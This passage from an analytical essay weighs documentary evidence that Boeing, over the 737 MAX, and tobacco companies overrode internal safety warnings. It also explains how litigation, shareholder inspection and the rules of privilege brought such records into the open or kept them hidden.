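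This warning of grave harm came more than four years before the plane was certified. Boeing answered that trained pilots would react in time. But on 30 March 2016, hours after managers approved the more powerful MCAS, Forkner asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing could argue that pilots already knew how to handle a runaway stabiliser, but the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, found that Boeing had not tested how crews would react amid all the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off.

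The weakest part of the case that Boeing overrode a safety warning is the evidence that the programme's leaders knew about it. Teal said he first learned of the ten-second result while preparing for his interview with the committee. Keith Leverkuhn, the programme's general manager, said he had not known of the test either.

### Two rejected features

In November 2012 Boeing's engineers mocked up a cockpit light for MCAS, but the company later dropped the light. According to notes of a May 2014 meeting, an MCAS failure would be minor if the plane alerted the crew and major if it did not. The notes mention the option of using the existing light for speed trim, a related system, but add that speed trim was "not all that reliable". Boeing used that light anyway and said it did the same job.

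This is weak evidence of an override. The proposed light would have come on when MCAS failed to activate, whereas in both crashes MCAS activated when it should not have. The light would at least have told pilots that MCAS existed. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, testified that a display showing each activation would have helped, but that is a different device from the one Boeing rejected.

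The rejection of synthetic airspeed is more serious. Airliners normally measure their speed from the pressure of air entering small tubes on the nose. A synthetic system makes a second estimate from satellite positioning, wind, the direction of the plane and its angle of attack, so it can expose a bad angle-of-attack sensor. Boeing's 787 already had one. In February 2013 a technical pilot objected that making the system standard on the 737 MAX would "likely jeopardize the Program directive" that pilots moving from the older 737 should not need simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the discount could have cost Boeing between $200 million and almost $400 million.

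In March 2014 an internal Boeing document recommended adding synthetic airspeed to both the older 737 and the MAX at the next suitable software update. It warned that false speed readings could set off continuous alarms the crew could not cancel, and that the 737, unlike every other Boeing model, had no way to replace bad readings with correct ones. The proposal was one of eight aimed at preventing accidents in which crews lost control of Boeing aircraft. Such accidents killed 1,493 people on board between 2002 and 2011.

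An engineer later complained internally that staff had raised the feature three times and that managers had rejected it because of cost and training. According to The Seattle Times, the complaint named Teal as the final decision-maker. If the complaint is accurate, this was an override, because cost and training are not reasons to think the danger was absent. But the House committee's report relies on press accounts of the complaint for Teal's role, and Leverkuhn said he had not heard of the idea until the press reported it. The feature might not have saved either plane. The committee suggests only that it could have given the Lion Air crew another clue, and notes that the Ethiopian crew correctly diagnosed the fault without it.

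### The factory manager

Ed Pierson supervised work at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembled the 737 MAX. On 9 June 2018 he emailed Scott Campbell, the 737's general manager, about exhausted workers, schedule pressure and declining quality. More than three dozen unfinished planes stood outside the factory, waiting for parts, and employees were doing jobs out of their normal order. Pierson wrote that for the first time in his life he was "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane".

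Pierson and Campbell met five weeks later. Pierson testified that he said the military would temporarily stop production over such problems, and that Campbell replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing continued to increase production.

| Test | One sensor | MCAS light | Synthetic airspeed | Slow test pilot | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of warning | December 2015, June 2016 | November 2012, May 2014 | February 2013, March 2014 | November 2012 | June and July 2018 |
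| Pages in the committee's report | 107–111 | 90–91 | 169–172 | 113–117 | 18–19, 165–167 |
| Named a particular harm | In part: asked about a fault, and a colleague described the danger | In part: a "major" failure, but a different one | Passes: false readings and loss of control | Passes: loss of the plane | In part: defects, but no specific one |
| Came before the decision | Passes | Not shown: decision undated | In part: final refusal undated | Passes | Passes |
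| Reached someone able to stop or change the product | In part: a meeting that could change the software | Not shown | In part: according to a complaint | Not shown | Passes: the 737's general manager |
| Went ahead unresolved | Fails: answered, though wrongly | Disputed: Boeing used another light | Passes, if the complaint is accurate | In part: relied on pilots' training | Passes, on Pierson's account |
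| Record of what the decider knew | Not shown: Teal denied knowing | Not shown | In part: no note from Teal | Not shown: both managers denied knowing | In part: his email, but only his word for the reply |

The warnings about the factory and synthetic airspeed come closest to having been overridden, but neither was about MCAS. Investigators did not trace the crashes to rushed work at the Renton factory. Lion Air's faulty sensor, for example, was a refurbished part that a mechanic in Indonesia had fitted the day before the crash. The engineers who did worry about MCAS got bad answers or had no documented way to reach the managers who approved it.

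### Jokes and concealment

The most famous line in the January 2020 release described the plane as "designed by clowns, who in turn are supervised by monkeys". An employee wrote it in April 2017, a month after the FAA had certified the 737 MAX. The employee expressed contempt for the company's engineering but didn't identify a fault that could be fixed or ask anyone to stop, so the joke doesn't necessarily show that anyone with authority was told the plane was dangerous. Other messages mocked regulators and airlines or complained about faulty training simulators. The House committee acknowledges that the simulator incidents it describes took place roughly a year or more after certification.

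Some less colourful records do show that Boeing withheld information. According to minutes from 2013, staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to speed trim because presenting it as new might have a "greater certification and training impact". Boeing told the committee that it had repeatedly informed the FAA about MCAS and had described it as new.

In August 2017 Boeing reported to its software supplier that an alert meant to appear when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet. Boeing postponed the repair until 2020 and prepared a notice for airlines that it never sent. By the time of the Lion Air crash it had delivered about 200 planes with the broken alert. But neither Boeing nor the FAA considered the alert critical to safety. The committee's account does not identify an employee who warned that leaving it broken could cause a crash, so the episode is much better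 evidence that Boeing concealed a problem than that it overrode a warning.

### A report by one party's staff

Democratic staff wrote the House committee's report, and its tone is sometimes prosecutorial. They call Boeing's silence about the slow test pilot "inexcusable" but concede on the same page that no rule required disclosure. Many footnotes cite documents "on file with the Committee", including the emails of June 2016, so readers cannot easily check the quoted lines in context. The report also contains small errors, such as dating Forkner's request about the manual to 30 March 2016 in the text and to 3 March in some notes.

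Other investigations support much of this account. A panel of international aviation authorities concluded that Boeing had given the FAA fragmented information about MCAS, and the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that early briefings had included little about it. The FAA's draft review after the first crash found gaps in what Boeing had shared, but no breach of the rules.

### Forkner's acquittal and the end of the Boeing case

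Prosecutors charged Forkner in October 2021 with deceiving the FAA about MCAS to help Boeing's sales. They relied heavily on his November 2016 messages, arguing that he had just discovered that MCAS worked at low speeds and then kept quiet. In January 2017 he again asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of a training document. His lawyers argued that the messages described a malfunctioning simulator, and that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the change.

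A Texas jury acquitted Forkner in March 2022 after less than two hours of deliberation. The verdict shows how differently people can read a chat message that looks like a confession, but it does not establish that Boeing had properly informed the FAA. The House committee had found no evidence that Forkner knew of the redesign when he asked to change the manual in March 2016.

The case against Boeing never reached a jury. In a January 2021 settlement, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA, while the Justice Department stated that senior managers had not facilitated the misconduct. Relatives of people killed in the crashes objected to the deal. A judge recognised them as crime victims' representatives in October 2022, and Boeing pleaded not guilty at a hearing in January 2023, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Boeing Company*. In 2024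 the department decided that Boeing had broken the settlement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea agreement.

In 2025, the Justice Department agreed to drop the charge under a new deal. In return, Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures, according to PBS's *Boeing won't face criminal charge over 737 Max crashes that killed hundreds* (2025). Boeing could also choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor (Fortune, 2025). The department had argued that a jury trial would risk ending without a conviction (Fortune, 2025). O'Connor dismissed the case that November, but complained that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public". An appeals court upheld the dismissal on 31 March 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026). Boeing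 avoids prosecution as long as it complies with the agreement, according to ch-aviation. As a result, no criminal trial has examined what managers above Forkner knew.

### What shareholders learned about the board

Shareholders wanted to know what Boeing's directors had done. Boeing is incorporated in Delaware, whose law lets shareholders inspect a company's books and records for a proper purpose. Investigating possible wrongdoing qualifies if they can show a "credible basis" for suspecting it, which is much less than proof. Unlike discovery, inspection comes before a lawsuit. This helps shareholders who sue directors on the company's behalf, because a judge will usually dismiss their case unless they allege detailed facts at the outset.

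Boeing's shareholders obtained more than 600,000 pages in this way, about as many as the House committee obtained. Public pension funds from New York and Colorado then led a lawsuit against the directors. The public learned much of what the records contained from the complaint and the judge's ruling on it.

In September 2021 Morgan Zurn, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, let the main claim proceed. Delaware law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting on a company's central risks, which for an aircraft manufacturer include crashes. According to the ruling, the records supported the allegation that before the Lion Air crash no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the board did not regularly discuss it, and no procedure required managers to report safety problems to directors. The board held its first call about the crash more than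 three weeks afterwards, and attendance was optional.

At that stage a judge assumes that the facts alleged are true. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid, so no trial tested the claim. Still, directors would struggle to argue that they often discussed safety if their minutes hardly mentioned it.

The inspection supports the accusation that the directors had failed to create a way for safety warnings to reach them. It is evidence against the claim that the board overrode them.

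In March 2025, Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records. Shareholders can now generally see only a fixed list of formal records, chiefly the minutes of board and committee meetings, the papers given to directors, and documents such as bylaws and annual accounts. They must describe their purpose and the records they want with "reasonable particularity". If a company has no minutes, a judge can order it to produce the nearest equivalent. To get other records, including most email, shareholders must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that those specific records are essential. Shareholders could probably still show that a board's minutes never mentioned safety, but they would find it much harder to obtain a chief executive's emails to directors or an engineer's warning that never reached the board.

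## Discovery in lawsuits: the tobacco archives

Shareholders in a Delaware company can no longer expect to see its employees' email, but someone suing the company can still demand it through discovery. Lawsuits against cigarette makers eventually produced the largest of the three troves this way, but they produced very little in the first 40 years. Smokers began suing in 1954, and by 1994 no US cigarette company had paid any of them compensation.

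### Why the early lawsuits failed

*Decades of Deceit* (Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton, 1999) divides the tobacco lawsuits into waves. All three lawyers represented Minnesota against the industry, so their account is partisan, but they support most of it with court orders and the companies' own documents. In the first wave, which began in the 1950s, smokers had to prove that cigarettes had caused their cancer and that the manufacturer could have foreseen the danger, and the companies disputed both. By the second wave, in the 1980s, every pack carried a health warning, and the companies argued that smokers knew the risks and had chosen to take them.

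Internal documents could have damaged either defence. In 1963 the general counsel of the cigarette maker Brown and Williamson wrote that "nicotine is addictive" and that the company was therefore in the business of selling an addictive drug. The company would have found that awkward to explain to a jury while arguing that smokers were free to stop. In 1970 David Hardy, an outside lawyer for the industry, warned the company that evidence of what its staff knew would have a "devastating" psychological effect on a judge and jury.

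The companies kept such papers out of court mainly by making them too expensive to get. In a 1988 memo, a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds, the maker of Camel, paraphrased General Patton to say that the company had won its cases by making the other side spend all its money. Reynolds's lawyers resisted even routine requests, so a smoker's lawyer needed a hearing and a court order to obtain anything. They also questioned plaintiffs and expert witnesses at great length, and arranged dozens of interviews with minor witnesses around the country in the last days before a trial.

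When a judge did order the companies to hand over documents, the companies asked for a protective order limiting who could see them. Under such an order, the lawyer who had won the documents could not share them with the next smoker's lawyer, who had to make the same requests and face the same objections. Smokers' lawyers therefore accumulated much less evidence over four decades of lawsuits than they might have.

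The New Jersey case of Cipollone v. Liggett Group went furthest. *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents* (Walburn, 1999) reports that Cipollone and other 1980s cases produced about 1.7 million pages of documents. In 1988 a jury awarded the Cipollone family $400,000, but an appeals court overturned the award. After ten years the family's law firm asked to withdraw from its tobacco cases, partly because of the cost.

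### The Lartigue trial

At a 1960 trial, the jury sided with R.J. Reynolds against a claim that smoking had given a man named Lartigue lung cancer. The judge later regretted not asking the jurors a separate question about causation, and was sure they had decided that the plaintiff had failed to prove it. An appeals court upheld the verdict in 1963, reasoning that a manufacturer is not "an insurer against the unknowable".

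Reynolds's own files contained a document about that supposedly unknowable danger, a 1953 survey of published research on tobacco and cancer by Claude Teague, one of the company's scientists. He noted that lung cancer and cigarette smoking had increased together, and wrote that clinical studies "tend to confirm the relationship between heavy and prolonged tobacco smoking" and the disease.

Ciresi and colleagues are too confident when they write that documents like this would surely have changed the verdict. Teague's survey summarised studies that Lartigue's lawyers could have presented through their own experts, and it could not show what had caused Lartigue's cancer. It would have been most useful for cross-examining the company's witnesses, who would have struggled to dismiss a link that a Reynolds scientist had taken seriously seven years earlier. It would also have made it harder for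 the appeals court to treat the danger as unknowable.

Better evidence of the industry's private opinion was in England. In 1958 three British scientists, at least one of them from British American Tobacco (BAT), visited US industry officials and scientists. They reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. BAT produced no documents in US litigation until Minnesota sued.

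### The Brown and Williamson papers

In 1994 Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for Brown and Williamson, made public about 4,000 pages he had copied from the files of the company and its British affiliates in the BAT group. The documents described how the companies had used lawyers and public relations to avoid liability for the diseases smoking causes. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* devoted an issue to the documents the next year.

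Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), worked with the university's library to put a Brown and Williamson collection online. The collection held 1,381 documents, or about 9,000 pages, according to Glantz (2025) in *ABC Day One story on tobacco industry documents available here*. Brown and Williamson sued the university to get the papers back and lost.

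Like Frances Haugen, Williams could copy only the documents his job gave him access to. But the leak was so sensational that many lawyers thought they needed no more documents. Minnesota's lawyers suspected that the most important ones were still in the companies' files.

### How Minnesota obtained 35 million pages

In August 1994, Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the main cigarette companies and two trade groups to recover what they had spent treating smokers. The companies could not easily defend themselves against a state by arguing that the plaintiff had chosen to smoke, and the plaintiffs could afford a legal fight that would have bankrupted a single family.

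The companies first offered only the documents they had already produced in other cases. Minnesota refused and sent its own requests. The companies' lawyers replied that they did not understand terms such as "smoking and health" and "document destruction policies", so Minnesota had to keep asking the judge, Kenneth Fitzpatrick, for orders.

Its most valuable demand was for the companies' own indexes. After the Cipollone case, the industry's lawyers had begun cataloguing every document on smoking and health, and Reynolds said it had spent $90 million on its catalogue. The companies first claimed to have no index covered by the judge's order, then argued that the indexes were work product, material that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit and can usually keep from their opponents.

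Fitzpatrick examined samples privately and found a compromise. The companies could black out anything that revealed a lawyer's opinion, but they had to disclose basic facts such as each document's number, date, author, recipients and title. He calculated that five lawyers, reading a page a minute for 12 hours a day, five days a week, would need nine years to get through the nine million pages then expected. At that speed, the 35 million pages that eventually arrived would have taken them about 37 years. The companies appealed as far as the US Supreme Court and lost. Minnesota needed 16 months and eight orders from Fitzpatrick to get the indexes, but its lawyers could then ask for documents by name and notice when one was missing.

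Minnesota also pursued the companies' affiliates. Philip Morris carried out some of its most important health research through foreign subsidiaries, including a laboratory in Cologne. A senior officer described the city as a place to do things "which we are reluctant to do in this country". A handwritten note from the files of Thomas Osdene, a former director of research, began with an instruction to ship all documents to Cologne. When Minnesota's lawyers questioned Osdene under oath about the note, he invoked his right not to incriminate himself.

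In March 1997 Judge Fitzpatrick ruled that Philip Morris had to search its affiliates' files, and called its failure to do so "an egregious attempt to hide information". American Tobacco never fully obeyed a similar order. Fitzpatrick fined the company and Brown and Williamson, which had absorbed it, a total of $500,000. He also told jurors they could assume the missing research would have hurt the companies' case.

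| Company | Pages produced before Minnesota sued | Pages produced for Minnesota |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and Williamson | 1,350 | More than 4 million |
| Philip Morris | About 140,000 | More than 6 million |
| BAT group | None | Several million |
| All defendants | Several million | About 35 million |

The companies delivered the American documents to a depository in Minneapolis and the BAT group's to another in Guildford, England. Minnesota's lawyers went through them page by page, including thousands of pages about beetles that eat tobacco. Walburn recalls that they copied 1% to 2% of the Minneapolis documents as possible trial exhibits. Every other state with a tobacco lawsuit later used this selection, a kind of sharing that the earlier cases had lacked.

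The last big batch came in April 1998, near the end of the trial, when the companies lost a long fight over legal privilege and handed over about 39,000 documents they had withheld.

### From evidence to public archive

The parties settled on 8 May 1998, just before the jury was due to begin deliberating. The companies agreed to pay Minnesota an estimated $6.1 billion over 25 years and Blue Cross $469 million over five. The settlement also required both depositories to stay open to the public. Settlements often end public access to evidence, because the two sides can agree to keep it confidential or return it.

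However, few people could travel to Minneapolis or Guildford to read paper files. A further settlement between the companies and 46 states in November 1998 created a foundation now called Truth Initiative. According to the UCSF Industry Documents Library, the foundation paid UCSF to build an online archive, starting with 40 million pages that the companies had supplied through the states' attorneys general. The archive opened in 2002.

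The archive has kept growing, partly because UCSF adds documents from newer lawsuits. In 2026 it held about 20 million tobacco documents, according to Glantz in *UCSF Makes Internal Firearm Industry Documents Public*. About 4.9 million of them came from the e-cigarette company Juul Labs. At an earlier count, the archive held 17.7 million documents totaling 103 million pages. The Facebook and Boeing collections are far smaller.

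### Teague's survey

Tobacco companies had been selling cigarettes for decades when their scientists began to worry, so there was no equivalent of a new aircraft's certification date. An override would usually mean deciding to keep selling cigarettes unchanged after a warning. Proof that a company knew of a danger is therefore easy to mistake for proof that it overrode someone who warned of it.

Teague's survey is good evidence of what Reynolds knew, because it shows that one of the company's scientists had connected smoking with lung cancer in writing by 1953. In January 1954 Reynolds joined other manufacturers in a newspaper advertisement that stated, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health." Reynolds could reply that a suspected link is not an established one, but the advertisement gave readers no hint that a Reynolds scientist had found the evidence worrying.

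The survey is weak evidence of an override because Ciresi and colleagues do not name anyone who received it or quote any recommendation from it. Teague may have sent it to an executive who could have changed the product, or it may have stayed in the research department.

Some later records come closer to showing an overridden warning. In 1964 Helmut Wakeham, the head of research at Philip Morris, recommended that management accept the US surgeon general's new report on smoking for internal technical purposes and work on curing the harms it described. He added that failing to do medical research could lead to accusations of negligence. In 1980 a proposal circulated at the highest levels of BAT to admit that smoking could cause fatal diseases and was addictive. BAT's leaders apparently rejected it because of what a BAT document called "the severe constraint of the American legal position",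 without showing that it was wrong. But the proposal concerned what BAT should tell the public, so the episode is better evidence of concealment than of a refusal to change a dangerous product.

### The closing of Reynolds's animal laboratory

In 1967 Reynolds opened a laboratory, nicknamed the "mouse house", where scientists made mice, rats and rabbits inhale cigarette smoke. Preliminary results included "a diffuse, marked emphysema throughout the lungs". In March 1970 the company suddenly closed its biological research division and dismissed 26 scientists. One of them, Joseph Bumgarner, testified in 1996 that they had to surrender their notebooks to the legal department. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientist Says Reynolds Feared Test Results* (1996) reports that he strongly suspected Reynolds had fired them because a court could subpoena any of their work.

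A lawyer for Reynolds gave the newspaper a different reason. He said that most of the division's work had been for the company's other businesses, and that Reynolds needed it less after selling one subsidiary and dropping plans to buy another company. He added that the emphysema work had produced no breakthrough and that other researchers were doing similar studies.

Bumgarner was guessing at his employer's motives, but a memo in BAT's files supports him. It attributed the closure to a "tacit agreement" between the heads of the US companies not to do biological research in-house. The president of Philip Morris had complained to the president of Reynolds after learning of the experiments, and a "sudden reorganization" followed. Philip Morris certainly knew about the work. *The Criminal Case Against the Tobacco Industry*, by Bergman and Zill, reproduces a December 1969 Philip Morris memo recording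 that a Reynolds scientist had mentioned producing emphysema in rats.

The lawyer Fitzpatrick appointed to review the companies' privilege claims concluded that the companies had probably agreed to avoid or limit such research, and that they had not rebutted the evidence. This was a ruling on which documents they had to disclose, and no jury considered it. The closure may not have been a secret by then. A headline in the State Library of North Carolina's *N&O Index Card*, dated 26 December 1992, reads "Documents show RJR halted tests on smoking". The Minnesota case added a rival's explanation for the closure.

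Even on the worst reading of the evidence, Reynolds stopped an investigation before it could produce a firmer warning. The animals' lungs gave the company reason to fear that its cigarettes caused emphysema, but the memo from BAT's files indicates only that Reynolds's president heard a competitor's complaint about the experiments, not that he saw the results or that any scientist had asked him to change the product.

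### Victor DeNoble's rats

Philip Morris hired Victor DeNoble in 1980 to help find a substitute for nicotine that would affect the brain in the same way without straining the heart. This required testing what nicotine did to rats, DeNoble told a federal court in *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*. In one test, rats with a tube in a vein could press two levers, and they kept pressing the one that delivered nicotine. They stopped when DeNoble gave them a drug that blocks nicotine's effects in the brain, but continued when he gave them one that blocks its effects only elsewhere in the body, which showed that they were seeking its effect on the brain.

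DeNoble presented the work at the company's New York headquarters in late 1982. He recalls that Ross Millhiser, a senior executive, asked why he should "risk a billion dollar industry on rats pressing a lever to get nicotine". The company let DeNoble submit a paper to a scientific journal, which accepted it, but in July 1983 his managers told him to withdraw it.

That November another executive, Shep Pollack, watched the rats and asked, "Does this mean that it's addicting?" A company lawyer told DeNoble not to answer. The lawyer then asked whether a government agency would use the same test to demonstrate addiction, and DeNoble said that the agency used exactly this procedure to show that people might abuse a drug. In January 1984 managers told him to expand the laboratory. On 5 April they closed it and ordered him to kill the animals. DeNoble testified that they told him they were doing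 so because the work conflicted with the industry's position in litigation.

Surviving papers support parts of this account. A 1983 memo recommending DeNoble for promotion confirms that much of his work was too sensitive to circulate below director level. In 1986, after he had moved to another company, a Philip Morris lawyer accused him of breaking his confidentiality agreement by presenting results at a conference. Philip Morris later said it had not released the research because it was proprietary. DeNoble's memory provides most of the evidence for what the executives said and why they closed the laboratory.

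DeNoble's results were also less conclusive than the story suggests. Nicotine was a weak reward for rats compared with cocaine, although alcohol is weak for them too. He had explained to managers in memos that pressing a lever for a drug does not by itself prove addiction. When he took nicotine away from rats that had received it regularly, their behaviour did not change, which counted against physical dependence. He says this was the only study that Philip Morris encouraged him to publish. This selective approach to publication suggests that the company wanted to mislead people about the evidence, even if some executives sincerely thought the question was still open.

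DeNoble's testimony shows that senior managers had reason to think nicotine was addictive. He does not describe asking them to withdraw or change a cigarette, so it is hard to identify a warning that they overrode. His team had a promising candidate for a safer nicotine substitute, and a record of executives refusing to pursue it for legal reasons would have been strong evidence of an overridden warning. But DeNoble says the search for a substitute had already slowed because the laboratory could not get enough of the chemicals.

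| Test | Teague's survey, 1953 | Animal laboratory, 1970 | DeNoble's research, 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the company knew of a danger | Strong: a scientist linked smoking to lung cancer | Strong: its own tests found emphysema in animals | Strong: executives saw the nicotine results |
| Named a particular harm | Passes | Passes | In part: a sign of addiction, not proof |
| Came before the decision | Not shown: no particular decision identified | Passes | Passes |
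| Reached someone able to stop or change the product | Not shown | Not shown: the president knew of the tests, perhaps not the results | Passes: Millhiser and Pollack |
| Went ahead unresolved | In part: sales continued, but no refused request | In part: sales continued and the tests ended | In part: sales continued and the research ended |
| Record of what the decider knew | Not shown | In part: a memo in a rival's files | In part: DeNoble's testimony |

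### The racketeering judgment of 2006

Because Minnesota settled, its jury never ruled on the documents, but a federal judge did eight years later. The US government had sued the main companies in 1999 under a civil racketeering law, which applies to organisations that carry on a pattern of crimes such as fraud. Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against most of them on 17 August 2006 but did not find Liggett liable. She wrote that the companies had "suppressed research", "destroyed documents" and manipulated nicotine to keep people addicted, according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*. An appeals court unanimously upheld the liability finding and almost all of her remedies in 2009 (on 22 May, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids).

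Kessler's (2006) judgment in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* is more careful about dates than many accounts of the documents. Kessler found a scheme to defraud consumers in "most, but not all" of the areas the government alleged. She concluded that scientists had not yet reached a consensus between 1953 and 1964, but that the companies privately recognised the growing evidence while denying it in public. The lack of consensus slightly weakens the case against Reynolds over Teague's survey, which came more than a decade before the surgeon general's report, but it does not excuse the advertisement.

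Kessler's findings are much stronger evidence than a plaintiff's complaint because she reached them after a full trial in which the companies could challenge the documents and witnesses. But the government, like Haugen in her complaints to the SEC, alleged deception, so it did not have to prove that a particular executive had overruled a particular scientist.

According to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al*, Kessler also ordered the companies to keep publishing documents from US smoking lawsuits for 15 years. UCSF's copies do not depend on that order.

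### What the archive lacks

Glantz and colleagues published their first analysis of the Brown and Williamson papers in 1995 as *Looking Through a Keyhole at the Tobacco Industry*. Far more documents are available now, but the record is still incomplete. American Tobacco never produced everything that Fitzpatrick demanded. In 2004 Kessler found that eleven Philip Morris executives "at the highest corporate level" had broken her order to preserve documents. She barred them from testifying and fined the company $2.75 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Any replies to scientists among the lost records would have been the most useful for judging whether executives overrode a warning.

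The best-known documents are also a biased sample, because the plaintiffs selected them as trial exhibits. The UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Minnesota Documents* page calls the selection "incriminating". During the privilege dispute, the companies accused Minnesota of cherry-picking but offered no internal documents of their own to show that the selection was unrepresentative.

Outsiders can check for this bias better than they could with Haugen's files, because they can search millions of documents that Minnesota's lawyers passed over, including any in which executives listened to a scientist and changed a product. But the relevant documents are hard to find. A search for "cancer" or "addiction" will miss a decision that an executive recorded only as a change to next year's research budget.

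## How companies keep warnings out of the record

The roughly 39,000 documents that the cigarette makers surrendered in April 1998 had existed for years, some for decades, but the companies' lawyers had withheld them as confidential legal advice. Other warnings never reach a courtroom because somebody deletes the records, or because employees learn to deliver bad news by telephone. Much of this is legal, and it can leave outsiders unable to tell whether executives overrode a warning or nobody gave one.

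### What privilege protects

Attorney-client privilege lets a client refuse to disclose confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. A company can claim the privilege for messages between its employees and its lawyers, but it must show that the lawyers were giving legal advice and not, for example, managing research. The company normally lists each document it withholds in a privilege log, with the date, author, recipients and subject, so that its opponent can decide which claims to challenge.

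Attorney-client privilege protects legal advice but not the facts behind it. In the invented launch of an email assistant, copying in a lawyer would not by itself make the engineer's report on the failed filter privileged. If the head of product then asked the lawyer whether launching would break the law, the question and the answer would both be privileged.

A related rule protects work product, such as the cigarette companies' indexes. An opponent can obtain the factual parts by showing that it has a substantial need for them and no reasonable way to get the equivalent elsewhere. The rule protects lawyers' opinions of the case much more strongly.

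Under the crime-fraud exception, a client loses attorney-client privilege and work-product protection for communications that furthered a crime or fraud. A company may privately ask a lawyer how to defend itself over a past fraud, but not how to commit a new one or continue an old one. In a lawsuit over Meta's downloading of pirated material, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused in September 2025 to apply the exception to a document written after the alleged crime.

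A party invoking the exception usually needs some evidence before a judge will read the disputed documents in private. Ciresi and colleagues explain that, to obtain the documents under Minnesota law, a party needed "prima facie" evidence, which would support the accusation if nobody rebutted it. The District of Columbia requires probable cause, and some courts require proof that wrongdoing is more likely than not. A judge can apply the exception without finding the client guilty.

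### Cigarette research in the lawyers' files

In 1970, the industry lawyer David Hardy predicted that internal evidence would be "devastating" in court. His letter to Brown and Williamson singled out statements by employees that smoking caused a disease, or that "certain ingredients are dangerous and should be removed". These could support punitive damages because they could show that the company had been reckless. A written request to remove a dangerous ingredient is also the kind of internal warning that could prove an override. The passage that Ciresi and colleagues quote helps explain why lawyers wanted to control what scientists wrote, though it does not tell anyone to hide documents.

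In the Minnesota case, R.J. Reynolds claimed privilege for more than 19,000 documents about scientific research, about 40% of all its privilege claims. They included more than 2,500 reports by Frank Colby, whom Reynolds described as a consultant to its legal department. When Minnesota's lawyers asked Colby whether he had really written his analyses for the whole company, he said the work "was channeled through the lawyers mostly". Reynolds's privilege log described a 1955 report titled "Lung Cancer - Smoking Studies" as confidential information to help lawyers advise on "a smoking and health issue".

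Lawyers also helped decide what scientists studied. They selected some of the research, known as special projects, at the Council for Tobacco Research, which the industry presented as independent. According to a document from the cigarette maker Liggett, if the council's scientific director did not like a proposal, "it became a lawyers' special project". The chairman of the council's own scientific board suggested renaming it the Council for Legally Permitted Tobacco Research. The companies claimed privilege for the results of the special projects.

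Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick appointed the lawyer Mark Gehan to review the companies' claims. In his 1997 *Report of Special Master*, Gehan found substantial evidence that industry lawyers were "a driving force" behind the suppression of research. He exempted the ordinary grants that the council's scientific board had approved.

### Sorting 230,000 claims

The companies eventually claimed privilege for more than 230,000 documents. Fitzpatrick had calculated that one person would need 12,500 hours to review even a smaller number, at five minutes each. The companies wanted a separate ruling on every document, starting with about 20. Fitzpatrick instead told Gehan to rule on whole categories, such as scientific research, advertising and public statements.

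Gehan picked random samples of the documents and, before reading them, told the companies which ones he had picked so that they could defend their claims. The companies promptly dropped many of those claims. Minnesota complained that this would distort the sample, and Gehan kept the documents in it.

In February 1998 he recommended releasing four of the 14 categories: scientific research, special projects, public statements about health, and documents that other courts had already ruled were not privileged or that Minnesota had picked out. Some of these documents had never qualified for privilege, and others lost it under the crime-fraud exception. The four categories held about one in six of the disputed documents. Minnesota's Supreme Court called line-by-line review "an impossibility" but did not decide whether Fitzpatrick's method was proper. On 6 April the US Supreme Court refused to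 delay the release.

The method was rough because a file labelled "scientific research" could contain a genuine request for legal advice, and nobody checked every page before releasing it. But the companies had ample opportunity to object, and in two rounds of hearings they called only one witness, to discuss two documents. The method also left a good deal hidden, because Gehan did not release a separate category of documents about destroying records.

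### What the released files added

One of the released documents is a memo by Reynolds's outside lawyers about Claude Teague's 1953 survey of cancer research. Teague recalled that the legal department had advised against circulating the survey, and he believed that the general counsel, Henry Ramm, had advised collecting and destroying the copies. His account does not show that an executive read the survey, but it suggests why evidence of that might be missing.

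Another document concludes that a law firm's analysis prompted Philip Morris to close Victor DeNoble's nicotine laboratory. It quotes the firm's view that such research "seems ill-advised from a litigation point of view." But the firm sent the analysis in July 1984, three months after the laboratory closed, so it cannot have prompted the closure. The lawyers may well have given similar advice earlier, since DeNoble recalled managers blaming the closure on the industry's position in litigation.

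In a 1969 memo on "invalidating" reports, Reynolds's research director, Murray Senkus, wrote that if the company's defence against lawsuits required it, "we will promptly remove all such reports from our files". Reynolds could give misinterpreted data as the reason, or have the authors rewrite the objectionable sections. The Associated Press reported that Reynolds already invalidated about 15 reports a year for reasons such as errors and speculation, and that nothing shown in court that day suggested it had removed any. David Bernick, a lawyer for the industry, said the documents' presence in court showed that the companies had preserved them.

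The memo proves that Reynolds considered removing evidence to protect itself in court, but not that it did so. Bernick's reply is still weaker than it sounds, because the surviving documents cannot show what else was once in the files.

According to notes of a 1986 meeting at British American Tobacco (BAT), the company's chairman did not want to be seen adopting a policy of destroying documents only once lawsuits threatened. The attendees therefore decided against a formal policy and agreed that the research centre would "spring clean" loose papers, which could include destroying earlier drafts.

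### Meta's lawyers and its researchers

The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023 over harm to teenagers. Meta handed over four exchanges in which its researchers discussed advice from the company's lawyers, then took them back, claiming they were privileged. The exchanges dated from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta already faced federal lawsuits over young users' mental health.

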